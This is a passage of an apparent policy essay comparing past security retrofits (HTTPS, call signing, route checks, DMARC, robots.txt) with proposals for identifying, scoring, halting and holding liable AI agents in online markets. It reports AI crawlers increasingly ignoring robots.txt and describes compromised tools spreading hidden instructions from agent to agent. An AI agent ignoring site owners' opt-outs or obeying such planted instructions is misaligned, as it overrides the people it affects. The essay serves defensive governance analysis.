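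A cascade is the hardest case. If it spreads through a tool server, the server's operator can switch the tool off for every agent that uses it, identified or not. If it spreads from agent to agent, the result depends on who deals with whom. In the earlier example, a limit on agents' contacts ends an outbreak once it covers more than two-thirds of agents, so 70% coverage is enough if agents meet at random. But if the agents with the limit refuse to deal with the rest, the agents without it meet only one another. Each compromised agent then compromises 1.5 others on average, and the outbreak keeps growing among them. The agents with the limit are safe from it only as long as the two groups share no tools.

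Private machines may share a weakness even if their owners have no contact. SentinelLABS found that the same three model families ranked highest by every measure, and that 48% of the servers had a model in the same compressed format. A flaw in that format could affect tens of thousands of machines at once. The developers could publish a fix within days, but each owner would have to install it.

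## What made earlier safety additions to open networks succeed or fail?

Engineers have added safety controls to other open networks, often long after millions of people had started using them. Five of these additions are relevant to agent markets: encryption for websites, signatures on phone calls, checks on internet routes, authentication for email, and a file websites use to ask crawlers to stay away. None was adopted by everyone, but some did far more good than others.

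### Free certificates, then browser warnings

HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, so nobody in between can read or change the data. The site needs a certificate, which is a signed statement that a key belongs to the site's domain. Certificates used to cost money and take manual work, and most sites went without them. In September 2015 Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit project, began issuing them for free. Its system gives the site's software a random string, checks that the string appears on the site, and issues the certificate. The site's software later renews the certificate automatically.

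ISRG (2025), the organisation behind Let's Encrypt, reports that the encrypted share of Firefox users' connections rose from below 30% to about 80% in roughly five years, then levelled off. In the United States, the share is close to 95%. ISRG's director, Aas (2025), gives a higher starting point of 39% of page loads in *A Note from our Executive Director*, so the size of the rise depends on what is counted. In July 2026, 94.6% of all requests on Cloudflare's network and 98.9% of those from people were encrypted, according to TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026).

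A site that installed a certificate in 2015 got the full benefit that day, because every browser could already check certificates. Browsers didn't yet recognise Let's Encrypt as an issuer, so IdenTrust, an established issuer, vouched for its certificates. Large hosts then signed up their customers in bulk. ISRG, which runs Let's Encrypt, credits the website builders Squarespace and Shopify with helping it reach a million certificates a day in September 2018.

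Browser makers could penalise sites that still did not encrypt their pages. Google's Chrome began to mark unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers as "not secure" in January 2017, and all unencrypted pages in July 2018. Google also announced that Chrome would turn on its "Always Use Secure Connections" setting by default from October 2026, as Feedbagel's *HTTPS Adoption doubled this year* notes. The timing probably mattered, because small sites could already encrypt their pages for free when the warnings began.

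Nobody counts eavesdropping directly, but someone snooping on a café's wifi can now read very little of what customers send to websites. HTTPS was meant to prevent this kind of snooping, and it has succeeded at that about as well as a retrofit can.

### Signed phone calls

Phone scammers often "spoof" their calls, which means they display a number that isn't theirs. STIR/SHAKEN is a system for signing calls, and American law has required large phone companies to use it on their internet-based networks since mid-2021. FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal from the American communications regulator, explains how it works:

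1. The caller's phone company signs a short message containing the caller's number and a grade. An A means that the company knows the customer and has verified the customer's link to that number. A B means that it knows only the customer. A C means that it can vouch for neither, as with many calls from abroad.
2. The signature travels with the call through any carriers in between.
3. The recipient's phone company checks the signature, and can use the grade when it decides whether to label or block the call.

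Phone calls often lose their caller-ID signatures before they arrive. Only 54.8% of calls arrived signed in August 2026, the highest share yet (TransNexus, *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026*, 2026). TNS (2026) found that about 85% of traffic between the seven largest American carriers is signed, but only about 20% for the rest. The system works only on internet-based networks, so a single carrier with older equipment can cause a call to lose its signature. If a call crosses four carriers and each has a 90% chance of passing the signature on, the signature arrives 66% of the time.

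The grades are also unreliable, because each phone company grades its own customers. An identity company reported, in comments the FCC cites, that 48% of illegal calls had an A. The American Bankers Association found that more than half of 12,900 calls faking the numbers of 47 large companies had an A or a B. In the best-known case, Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 spoofed calls that played a fake recording of President Biden's voice.

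Many companies could refuse the worst offenders, but few do. One call-analysis firm told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it studied, so the culprits don't seem hard to find. But the carriers that pass on these calls earn money from volume. The system's governing body, STI-GA, can also withdraw a company's right to sign calls, but it told the FCC that it had never permanently done so on its own initiative except over unpaid fees or missing revenue data. In its annual report, STI-GA (2026) describes a review that found 52 candidates for removal but led to only a few removals. It also explains that a company removed from the FCC's database may have a second entry there, perhaps under an affiliate's name, which is much like whitewashing.

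Robocalls (automated calls, some of them legal) have barely declined. Americans received 50 to 55 billion a year for five years, with 52.5 billion in 2025, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*. The total for the 12 months to July 2026 was 48.7 billion, the lowest since 2022, but monthly volume had been rising since October (ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one-year high in July* (2026)). Complaints about illegal robocalls remain well below their 2017 peak, which the Federal Trade Commission attributes to law enforcement (Orrick, 2026). The numbers might have been higher without call signing, since signatures help investigators trace calls, but nobody can show by how much.

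The FCC proposes to make carriers check the companies they accept calls from, and to require the governing body to act on evidence of misuse. It has also begun to cut off some carriers itself, barring three Chinese state carriers from direct access to American phone numbers on 19 November 2026 (Mack (2026), in *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*).

### Checks on internet routes

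The internet consists of about 77,600 separate networks, which announce to one another which addresses they can reach. For most of the internet's history, networks accepted these announcements without checking them. A network that wrongly announced a bookshop's addresses, by mistake or to steal from the shop, could receive the traffic meant for it.

RPKI, standardised in 2012, lets the holder of a block of addresses publish a signed record of which network may announce it. Other networks can then compare announcements with these records and drop any that conflict. Publishing a record protects the holder at every network that checks, so early adopters gain something even if their neighbours do nothing.

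RPKI records covered 67.4% of routes on 29 June 2026, the highest share yet, according to Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026). Growth was slow for years, but it can be very fast where a few organisations control many addresses. Gouda, Fontugne and Testart (2025) calculated in *ru-RPKI-ready* that action by ten organisations could raise coverage of IPv4, the older and more common kind of address, by 7%. China's coverage then rose from 4% to 81% between April and July 2026, mostly because its national registry published records for the big state carriers (Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*).

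Far fewer networks check the records than publish them. *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates from several hundred to just over three thousand networks that check. But these networks include most of the large transit carriers, which connect smaller networks to one another. When a carrier drops a false route, it also protects the networks behind it. So although only a few percent of networks check, Kentik finds that invalid routes rarely reach more than a third of the internet.

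When only some networks check routes, their checks can hide a hijack from its victim. Suppose that network A sends its traffic for the bookshop through B and then C, and a hijacker announces the shop's addresses. B checks the records and drops the false route, so the route never reaches A. C doesn't check, so it accepts the false route and sends A's traffic to the hijacker, while everything A can see looks normal. The hijack would have been possible even without B's check. Across the combinations of networks that Chen, Li and colleagues modelled, such a hidden hijack would succeed 14.1% of the time. *Understanding stealthy BGP hijacking risk in the ROV era* (APNIC, 2025), a post about the same research, explains that this risk first rises and then falls as more networks check, and that the internet may now be past the peak.

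RPKI also covers only the network at the end of a route, so a hijacker can still claim to be a stop on the way to the right network. About 0.5% of networks have records that would expose this, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026).

Kentik credits the checks with helping to reduce major disruptions, but these still happen. For the first quarter of 2026, Noction (2026) cites a count of seven worldwide route leaks, in which a network passes on routes it shouldn't, and one worldwide hijack.

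### Email authentication

Email had the same weakness as caller ID, because a sender could write any address in the "From" line. DMARC, which a group of large email companies introduced in 2012, builds on two older checks. One checks whether the sending server is on a list of those allowed to send mail for a domain, and the other checks a signature. A message passes if at least one of these checks succeeds for the domain in the "From" line. The domain's owner also publishes a request that receivers do nothing about messages that fail, send them to the spam folder, or reject them.

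DMARC spread slowly until the largest mailbox providers made it a condition of delivery. Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have required it from bulk senders, which Google defines as those sending 5,000 or more messages a day to its users. Microsoft followed for its consumer accounts in May 2025. Google reported that its users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 265 billion. EasyDMARC, a company that sells DMARC tools, found that the share of 1.8 million popular domains with a valid DMARC record rose from 27% in 2023 to 48% in 2025. But the providers accept a DMARC policy of taking no action against mail that fails authentication, and under 8% of the domains had a policy of rejecting it.

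The fall in fraud is much harder to see. American victims of business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as a boss or supplier to get a payment redirected, reported losses of $2.9 billion in 2023 and $2.8 billion in 2024, according to the FBI. DMARC can stop a criminal from using the bookshop's exact domain, but not from registering a similar one or breaking into the shop's real account.

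### A file that relies on goodwill

A website's robots.txt file lists the pages that automated visitors, called crawlers, should leave alone. Martijn Koster, a software engineer, proposed it in 1994, and more than four in five websites now have one. The file is free and takes minutes to write. But a crawler can ignore it without consequence unless the site blocks the crawler by some other means. The formal standard, published in 2022, includes a warning that the file is not a form of access control.

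Robots.txt worked fairly well while most large crawlers belonged to search engines, which sent visitors back to the sites they read and had a reputation to protect. AI companies' crawlers offer sites less in return. TollBit, a company that charges AI firms for access to websites, found that the share of AI bots' requests that ignored the file rose from 3.3% in late 2024 to about 13% by mid-2025. Many companies also treat software that fetches a page at a user's request as exempt. Google says in its documentation that such tools generally ignore robots.txt, and a shopping agent would be in the same category.

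### What the successes had in common

The five cases differ most in who could refuse the people who didn't comply, and whether they wanted to:

| Control | Gain for an early adopter | Cost of joining | Who can refuse the rest | Main gaps | Effect on the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Full protection at once | Free and automatic | Browser makers, through warnings | Few, since only the site and the browser take part | Eavesdropping is much harder |
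| STIR/SHAKEN | Small while many calls arrive unsigned | Equipment and fees | Carriers and the regulator, though they rarely do | Every carrier on the way | Robocalls have barely declined |
| RPKI | Protection wherever networks check | Free records, some planning | Large transit carriers | Covers the origin, not the path | False routes spread less far |
| DMARC | Its own domain is harder to fake | A free record, some work to set up | Large mailbox providers | Similar domains, stolen accounts | Far less unauthenticated mail, similar fraud losses |
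| robots.txt | Only what crawlers choose to grant | Almost nothing | Nobody | Every crawler | More crawlers ignore it |

Five cases can't prove which conditions matter most, but they rule out some simple explanations. Ease of adoption isn't enough, because robots.txt is the easiest of the five to adopt and has the least force. A legal requirement isn't enough either, because Congress required call signing and it has done less than HTTPS, which spread largely without a law.

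For a safety addition to work, the operator that refuses bad traffic must also lose more from that traffic than it earns. Gmail's users complain to Google about spam, and a transit carrier's customers complain when their traffic disappears. But a phone carrier gets paid for passing on a scam call, so it has less reason to block it.

Timing matters too, because refusing everyone who doesn't comply blocks many honest people if it starts too early. In TransNexus's figures for August, robocalls made up 3.2% of all calls but only 1.6% of calls with an A, which were 33.8% of the total. If a phone company blocked every call without an A, it would stop 66 out of every 100 calls, including 2.7 of the 3.2 robocalls. That is about 24 ordinary calls blocked for each robocall, which no phone company could do. If nearly all honest callers had an A, the same rule would block few of their calls. Browser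 makers and mailbox providers avoided this problem by applying their rules narrowly at first. Chrome's first warnings covered only pages that asked for sensitive details, and Google's email rules applied first to bulk senders, who could most easily comply.

### A valid signature doesn't make an honest sender

All the controls with signatures prove something about where a message came from, but not that the sender behaves well, and people often confuse the two. By late 2020, according to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, 84% of phishing sites used HTTPS. Their certificates were accurate, because a fraudster who registers a domain does control it. Most certificates also reveal little about who the holder is. In the first quarter of 2026, 96.8% confirmed only control of a domain, not the name of a company (TechnologyChecker's *We Analyzed 8.7 Billion SSL Certificates in Q1 2026* (2026)).

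Free certificates may have helped some fraudsters at first. The blog post *Let's Encrypt Changed the Internet (for Better and Worse)*, by dechonet, points out that few fraudsters would have paid $150 to secure a fake PayPal page they needed for three days. Once certificates were free, visitors could no longer infer anything about a site's owner from the padlock in the browser.

The false A grades on phone calls carry valid signatures, but the signed statement is wrong because the company that made it didn't check or didn't care. Punishing the company can fix this, but better cryptography can't. In 2011 an intruder got the Dutch issuer DigiNotar to produce false certificates, which someone used to spy on Gmail users. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates within weeks, and it went bankrupt. By contrast, the FCC knows of no case in which the governing body for call-signing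 certificates has suspended or removed an issuer.

### What this means for agent identity

Basic agent identity looks affordable. An operator can publish a key on its own domain for almost nothing, as Web Bot Auth proposes, and a hosting company could set this up for thousands of agents at once, as Squarespace and Shopify did with certificates. The bookshop would then have a domain name for its translator, but not a legal name. Let's Encrypt never tried to check legal names, and doing so for agents would need an issuer that doesn't yet exist.

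Early adopters of agent signatures gain little. A website with a certificate could count on every browser to recognise it, but few shops check agents' signatures today. An agent that declares itself may even lose access, as Chen, Chen and Karray found. Shops could change this cheaply by giving signed agents advantages such as faster service or fewer puzzles to solve.

Some operators are also large enough to do what the browser makers did. Chan and colleagues suggest that a certification system could warn agents away from counterparties that lack safeguards, just as browsers flag sites without HTTPS. But a browser maker has little to gain from driving visitors away from a particular bookshop, whereas Amazon sells its own shopping assistant, so its warning about a rival's agent would be harder to trust.

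Agent identity most resembles the phone system when agents delegate work. If the bookshop's agent hires a translator that hires a proofreader, each agent in the chain has to pass on proof of who is behind the order, and each may earn more by not asking who that is. Chan and colleagues suggest tagging an agent's internet phone calls with the identity of the person who controls it, to discourage scams. Judging by the record of STIR/SHAKEN, such a tag would be only as reliable as the company that adds it. A platform that vouches for its own customers' agents should therefore have something to lose when it is wrong, such as a deposit or its right to vouch.

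The phone figures are somewhat encouraging. If a few dozen platforms vouched for most dishonest agents, as 25 carriers seem to do for illegal calls, other participants could watch those platforms instead of judging millions of agents one at a time.

### Reputation and circuit-breakers

Email comes closest to a working reputation system. Google requires bulk senders to keep the number of messages that users report as spam below three in every 1,000. DMARC makes that limit enforceable, because Google knows which domain to count the complaints against. A sender can move to a new domain, but it has to build up trust again because mailbox providers are suspicious of unfamiliar domains. This is an example of the newcomers' dues that Friedman and Resnick described.

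This works because Google does the scoring itself. It sees the messages, gets feedback from real recipients, and loses users if its scores are wrong. An open registry such as ERC-8004 has none of these advantages. A card network or a large marketplace could score sellers as Gmail scores senders. The bookshop could then be relying on a score it can't inspect, from a company that may have commercial reasons for ranking one translator above another.

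Of the five cases, the routing checks come closest to a circuit-breaker, though none is a true one. Each network drops bad routes without anyone's permission, and together the networks limit how far a mistake spreads, even though nobody can order a halt. A shared list of compromised tools could work the same way, and large agent operators would matter most, as transit carriers do in routing.

The hidden hijacks suggest a weakness in that plan. If the bookshop blocks a compromised tool but its translator doesn't, the tool's hidden instructions can still reach the shop inside the translation. The shop's own logs would show no contact with the tool, so the shop may take longer to find the cause than if it had used the tool itself.

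A circuit-breaker also lacks a clear rule for what counts as bad. Even with a published record to check routes against, over 80% of the invalid routes that two hijack-detection systems flagged were harmless mistakes, according to a study described by CableLabs. A circuit-breaker has no such record for a sudden rise in orders, which could come from an attack, a faulty update or Black Friday shopping.

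### Where the comparison breaks down

Organisations issue internet addresses, phone numbers and domains and record who holds them, so the engineers who added signatures could build on those records. No comparable organisation issues names to agents. Tying an agent to a domain partly fills this gap, but a determined cheat can keep buying new domains.

The older controls also deal with things that stay fairly constant. A certificate for the bookshop's website covers only the domain, so it remains accurate even if the shop changes every page. Buyers want to know whether an agent will do the job, and that can change with its next update.

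The biggest difference between the agent market and these earlier networks may be time. HTTPS took about five years to go from a minority of connections to four in five, and RPKI took 14 years to cover two-thirds of routes. The agent market is growing much faster than that. China's example shows that a retrofit can spread in a few months when a handful of organisations control most of a network. A few companies' products dominate agent shopping, so those companies could add safeguards that quickly if they chose to. People who run their own agents at home have no central operator, so HTTPS and RPKI are probably a better guide for them.

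## Who could require identification or order a halt?

A few companies could add safeguards to most shopping agents within months. Governments can already give binding orders to many of the firms that agents depend on, including banks, card networks and stablecoin issuers, but no authority covers the whole open market.

### NIST's voluntary work

NIST, the American standards agency, has published guidance on agents throughout 2026 but cannot require anyone to follow it. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), launched on 17 February, has three parts: voluntary guidelines to support standards that industry writes, help for open protocols, and research on how agents can prove their identity.

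The identity work started with *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a draft from NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, on how a company might identify the agents in its own systems. According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a note from the law firm Hogan Lovells, the project is not aimed at outside agents from untrusted sources, though later versions may cover them. For the bookshop, the translator is an outside agent of this kind.

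In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* recommended that every agent have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the person or system that operates it. This is harder for consumers' agents, because shops don't control them and they often log in as their owners. FIDO, an industry group that sets login standards, is in the early stages of work on agent credentials bound to a user. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

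*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, released by the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, is the publication that comes closest to dealing with halts. Its ten voluntary practices include building ways to shut an agent down quickly, keeping a channel open for reports from outsiders, and notifying the government. They are mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them. A "control incident" can include an agent making unauthorised payments on its own, but not one following an attacker's hidden instructions, because the attacker directed it. A cascade through a compromised tool would therefore mostly come under ordinary cybersecurity guidance.

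Voluntary guidance can become binding in practice. A government can require its contractors to follow it, and a bank's supervisor can ask why the bank ignored it. The law firm Pillsbury reports that NIST's centre planned sessions to collect feedback from finance, health care and education, where regulators already supervise many firms.

China has also published seven national standards covering how agents identify themselves, find one another, work together and call tools, according to Li (2026) in *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem*. A common format doesn't require anyone to register, but a later registration law could use it.

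### What financial regulators can already order

Financial regulators have binding powers over payment firms, and could use them to reach agents indirectly:

| Existing rule or power | What it could do in an agent market | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Banks must identify their account holders | Trace a card payment to a principal | Whether an agent or a person made the payment |
| The Bank of England can give directions to recognised payment systems, such as Visa Europe | Require agents to use marked payment tokens | Payments outside those systems |
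| America's GENIUS Act of 2025 requires stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze coins when lawfully ordered | Stop a known wallet | A thief who has already swapped the coins |
| European rules require payers to authenticate many online payments with two factors, such as a password and a phone | Make the owner approve a purchase | Exempt payments, including many below €30 |

The European rule also requires the authentication for an online payment to be linked to a specific amount and payee. If the bookshop's owner approves "up to $100 for a translation" and the agent chooses a translator later, the owner may have to approve the payment again. The second approval protects the owner but removes much of the benefit of having an agent.

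European law already requires firms to identify their trading algorithms and be able to stop them. Since 2018, investment firms that use algorithmic trading have had to notify their regulator, mark their orders with the algorithm responsible, and be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. Breeden's warning about agents that all sell together concerned financial markets, where regulators already have such powers. The United States requires anyone who trades more than $20 million of shares in a day to register as a large trader and give their brokers an identification number.

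A similar threshold for agents would exempt small owners. The bookshop wouldn't have to register if the rule covered only principals whose agents spent more than $10,000 a month. But a fraudster could stay below the limit by splitting the spending across many wallets. In share trading, licensed brokers know their customers and can add up their trades, but nobody has that role when two agents settle directly through x402.

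### How the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines AI systems broadly enough to include agents, though it doesn't mention them by name. It places duties on providers, who develop a system or put their name on it, and deployers, who use it in their work. If the bookshop rents an agent from a software company, the company is the provider and the shop is the deployer. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home to buy their own groceries is not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal use.

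The strictest duties apply to high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan, but not to buying a translation. Providers must register systems for high-risk uses in an EU database and design them so that a person can stop them. The database records each product, but not its running copies or their owners.

Another duty, which covers more ordinary agents, requires the provider of a system that deals directly with people to make sure they know it is an AI, unless that is obvious. This would help if the translator were a person, but it doesn't cover a conversation between two agents or require either agent to name its principal.

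The Act also gives public authorities some power to order a halt. National authorities can have a dangerous system withdrawn from the market, and the European Commission can require a provider to restrict or recall a general-purpose model. Each order applies to a particular product, so this would be a slow way to stop a cascade among agents built on many models. Nor could an order remove an open-weight model from the computers of people who had downloaded it.

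### Contracts and blame when software acts

American contract law has dealt with software agents since 1999. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person has seen the terms. If the bookshop's agent agrees to pay $80, the shop is probably bound by the deal.

Under a California law in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024, in a case where Air Canada's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about refunds. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and awarded the customer about 800 Canadian dollars.

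None of this lets a victim identify the principal. The customer knew whose website the chatbot was on, but the bookshop has only the translator's wallet address.

### When is a name worth asking for?

Flanagan (2026) suggests in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that settling liability is perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. The threat of a lawsuit can make an owner careful, but only if victims can find the owner and think a claim is worth the trouble.

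Suppose the translator could add a check that costs $1 per job and prevents a 2% chance of ruining $80 of work. The check prevents an average of $1.60 in damage per job, so it is worth having. But if 70% of victims can trace the owner and only half of those make a claim, the owner expects to pay $0.56 per job in compensation, which is less than the check costs.

Now suppose a marketplace has to refund every victim and can recover the money from any owner it can trace. The owner's expected cost rises to $1.12 per job, so the check pays for itself. The marketplace also has a reason to identify its sellers, because each job by an untraceable seller costs it $1.60 on average. A $20 identity check would pay for itself once the seller had done 13 jobs. The marketplace would then identify its regular sellers even if no law required it to, and might let occasional ones remain anonymous.

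This works only if an intermediary has to pay when a deal goes wrong. A law could make marketplaces liable, or a marketplace could promise refunds to attract buyers. If the bookshop deals with the translator directly, it has to ask for a name itself.

A deposit can sometimes replace identification. Flanagan points out that a service can establish that an agent is authorized to do something without learning who authorized it. Similarly, an $80 deposit held by a trusted evaluator would compensate the bookshop without a lawsuit. A deposit is less useful when the possible harm far exceeds the price. For example, a translation agent that leaks a client's unpublished book could cause losses of many thousands of dollars.

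### When there is nobody to sue

Some agents, such as abandoned ones, have no accountable principal. Reid and colleagues leave it to lawmakers to decide whether such agents should have legal personhood. Personhood would let victims sue the agent, but they would get nothing if it had no money. Victims face much the same problem when an owner is bankrupt or in an uncooperative country.

Car insurance offers a partial solution. British drivers must have insurance, and insurers fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. Payment firms or marketplaces could fund a similar body for agents. That would help victims, but it wouldn't deter untraceable owners, and honest owners would pay for the harm those owners cause through higher fees.

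A revised European product liability directive will make manufacturers liable for some harm caused by software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, but it doesn't compensate businesses for a bad purchase, so the bookshop couldn't use it to recover its $80.

### When thousands of owners each do a little harm

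Liability also fails when many reasonable acts cause harm together and, as Reid and colleagues put it, there is no decisive contributor to take action against. Suppose 10,000 agents notice the same discount and place orders within a minute, and the seller's system fails, causing a $1 million loss. The system would still have failed if any one of those orders had been missing, so no owner would be liable under the usual test of whether the harm would have happened anyway. Even if a court divided the loss equally, each owner would owe $100, less than it would cost to sue them.

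Courts have occasionally divided blame among companies. In 1980, California's Supreme Court heard from a woman who said a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy had given her cancer. She couldn't tell which company had made the pills, so the court allowed claims against the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. If the seller could tell which orders came from Muse and which from Grok, it could propose a similar division between Meta and xAI. Agents would have to identify the service that runs them, but not their users.

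The comparison has a weakness because the drug was allegedly defective, while each agent's order was lawful and sensible, so a court might find no wrongdoing to divide. For this kind of harm, a rule set in advance looks more promising. It could require companies with very large numbers of agents to spread out the agents' responses to the same signal.

### Could companies refuse or halt together?

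Visa may decide by itself not to serve an agent. If Visa, Mastercard and several banks agree to refuse the same agent, competition law may treat their agreement as a boycott. Three decisions of the US Supreme Court give an idea of the risk:

- In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that a gas industry association had refused its burner a seal of approval and that gas companies then wouldn't supply gas for it. The court allowed the lawsuit to go ahead.
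- In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private wires to a Texas broker without explaining why or giving him a hearing. The court held that the exchange's role as a regulator did not excuse this.
- In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a buying group had expelled a shop without a hearing. The court held that this wasn't automatically illegal, and that it mattered whether the group had market power or controlled something its rivals needed.

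Certifying agents could raise the same problem as the gas association's seal. The card networks would be especially exposed because sellers can hardly do without them. Each network plans to keep making its own decisions under Know Your Agent, which lowers this risk. European law also restricts agreements between competitors, but exempts those whose benefits outweigh the harm and reach consumers.

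A joint halt also raises the question of who pays for lost business. Suppose a marketplace with 1,000 orders a minute stops for 15 minutes and a tenth of the buyers never return. Its sellers lose 1,500 orders, or $30,000 if they make $20 on each. The marketplace's contracts may protect it from claims by its own sellers, but perhaps not from claims by everyone who relied on those sellers. Because much of the benefit of stopping a cascade goes to people outside the marketplace, an operator that fears lawsuits will tend to halt too late.

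American stock exchanges have more protection, because courts treat them as immune from damages claims when they act as regulators. In 2005, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of an investor's lawsuit against Nasdaq over trades the exchange had cancelled after a halt. A law could protect agent marketplaces similarly, but full immunity would give them less reason to avoid false alarms. Lawmakers could limit the immunity to halts that follow a published procedure and end within a fixed time.

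Operators would also need to share data, for example to discover that the same owner controls wallets on several platforms. If an identifier can be traced to a person, European privacy law requires a legal basis for sharing it and limits how companies may use it. American banks that register for an information-sharing scheme have legal protection when they use it to share suspicions of money laundering. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 similarly protected companies that shared technical signs of an attack, but Congress let it lapse in the autumn of 2025 before reviving it for a limited period. When in force, the Act protects companies for sharing a warning but not for stopping other people's transactions. These rules make a list of compromised tools much easier to share than a list of suspected owners.

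Reid and colleagues found that no standards body has yet convened the operators needed for a halt across services. A forum for them could settle practical matters before an emergency, such as who may declare one, what evidence they need and when the halt expires. Granting immunity would still require a law or a regulator's approval.

The United States may get an industry body with some of these powers. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. The plan involves six leading AI developers. If they were the only members, the organisation could set rules for their models, but it would leave out the payment firms, marketplaces and tool registries also needed for a halt.

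### Three views of who should be in charge

The argument for compulsory registration is that the people with the most to hide will stay out of any voluntary scheme. SpruceID, an identity company with a commercial interest in the question, told NIST that every agent doing work should have an identifier that can be traced to a responsible legal person. A law could also require all banks to start turning away unregistered agents on the same day, so that no bank would lose customers to a less strict competitor by refusing first.

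Registration would have to cover principals more than agents. One owner can start a thousand short-lived agents in an hour, and Flanagan notes that engineers are still working out when an identifier should refer to a piece of software and when to a single running copy. A national law would also have little force against a foreign owner unless payment firms enforced it on cross-border payments. The biggest drawback of registration may be the loss of privacy. An agent's instructions could show that someone needs a flight suited to a medical condition, has a certain budget and is secretly going to a job interview. A register that linked such requests would contain far more personal information than a list of websites visited.

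Supporters of voluntary standards would rely on several overlapping authorities, which Reid and colleagues call polycentric governance. An agent's owner chooses shared standards, and the agent looks for counterparties that have done the same and checks that they comply. Many bodies are already working on this. In March 2026 the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published guidance in *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), and the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, gave NIST its views in *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026). Engineers at the IETF, which develops internet standards, discussed agent identity in several groups at its recent San Francisco meeting, according to Flanagan.

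The best argument for this approach is that no government's authority extends as far as the market does. Different deals also need different proof. The bookshop might accept a deposit for a translation, while a hospital would want to deal with a verified company. With several issuers, no single government or company can shut everyone out, and a mistake by one issuer does less damage. But a dishonest owner can choose the most careless issuer, just as illegal callers choose careless phone companies. This approach therefore needs someone able and willing to revoke an issuer's standing.

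The third view is that payment and platform firms should lead, because they can act soonest. Unlike a government agency, they also lose customers if their checks are too strict. This argument is strongest for card payments, where a bank or shop bears the cost of fraud. It is much weaker for harm to third parties and for rules that could exclude a rival's agent. Amazon v. Perplexity showed that courts may limit the legal tools a platform can use against such agents, but courts usually hear a case long after the rival has been harmed.

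These positions are easier to combine than their supporters suggest. A law could require payment firms to identify principals whose spending exceeds a threshold, while standards bodies set the format for identification. Compulsory registration seems hard to justify for $80 purchases, where a deposit or refund can cover the loss.

### What if the block is a mistake?

Suppose a payment firm wrongly links the bookshop's agent to a fraud and blocks it on 1 December. The owner's options would depend on who was in charge:

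| Who is in charge | Where the owner could appeal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Government register | The agency, then a court | It may take months |
| Several voluntary authorities | The authority that made the decision, or a new issuer | Others may have copied the block |
| Payment and platform firms | The firm itself, under its contract | The firm reviews its own mistake |

A government agency would normally have to give reasons for blocking an agent, and a court could overrule it. This is the strongest formal right of appeal, but a shop whose agent brings in $100 of profit a day would lose $9,000 during a 90-day appeal. A mistaken block would also have the widest effect, because every firm would have to honour it.

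Under voluntary authorities, a blocked owner, honest or fraudulent, could get a credential elsewhere and resume trading within days. An honest owner might also find that twenty marketplaces had copied the original block and that nobody was responsible for correcting their lists. Each shared entry could name the authority that made it and expire unless that authority renews it.

When a company runs the scheme, an agent's owner has mostly the rights set out in the contract. The EU's Digital Services Act adds some protection for users of online platforms. A platform that suspends an account for breaking its rules must give reasons. All but the smallest platforms must also offer a free complaints process that doesn't rely on software alone, and users can take the dispute to an outside body, although its decision isn't binding. These rules could help a seller on a marketplace, but they weren't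 written for card networks, and a shop that refuses to serve an agent may not have to give the agent's owner a reason.

An owner who runs an agent under a pseudonym for fear of harassment may have to reveal their identity to appeal. The reviewer could instead ask the owner to sign the appeal with the agent's private key. This proves that the appeal comes from whoever controls the agent, which is enough to settle a dispute about what the agent did but not one about who the owner is.

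A faster remedy would be to let the agent keep working under tight limits while someone who had no part in the original decision reviews the case. The payment firm could allow the bookshop's agent $100 a day, paid into escrow, until the review is done. If the suspicion was right, the losses would stay small. The firm should make an exception when the agent is spreading hidden instructions, because a spending cap doesn't limit how many other agents that agent can reach.
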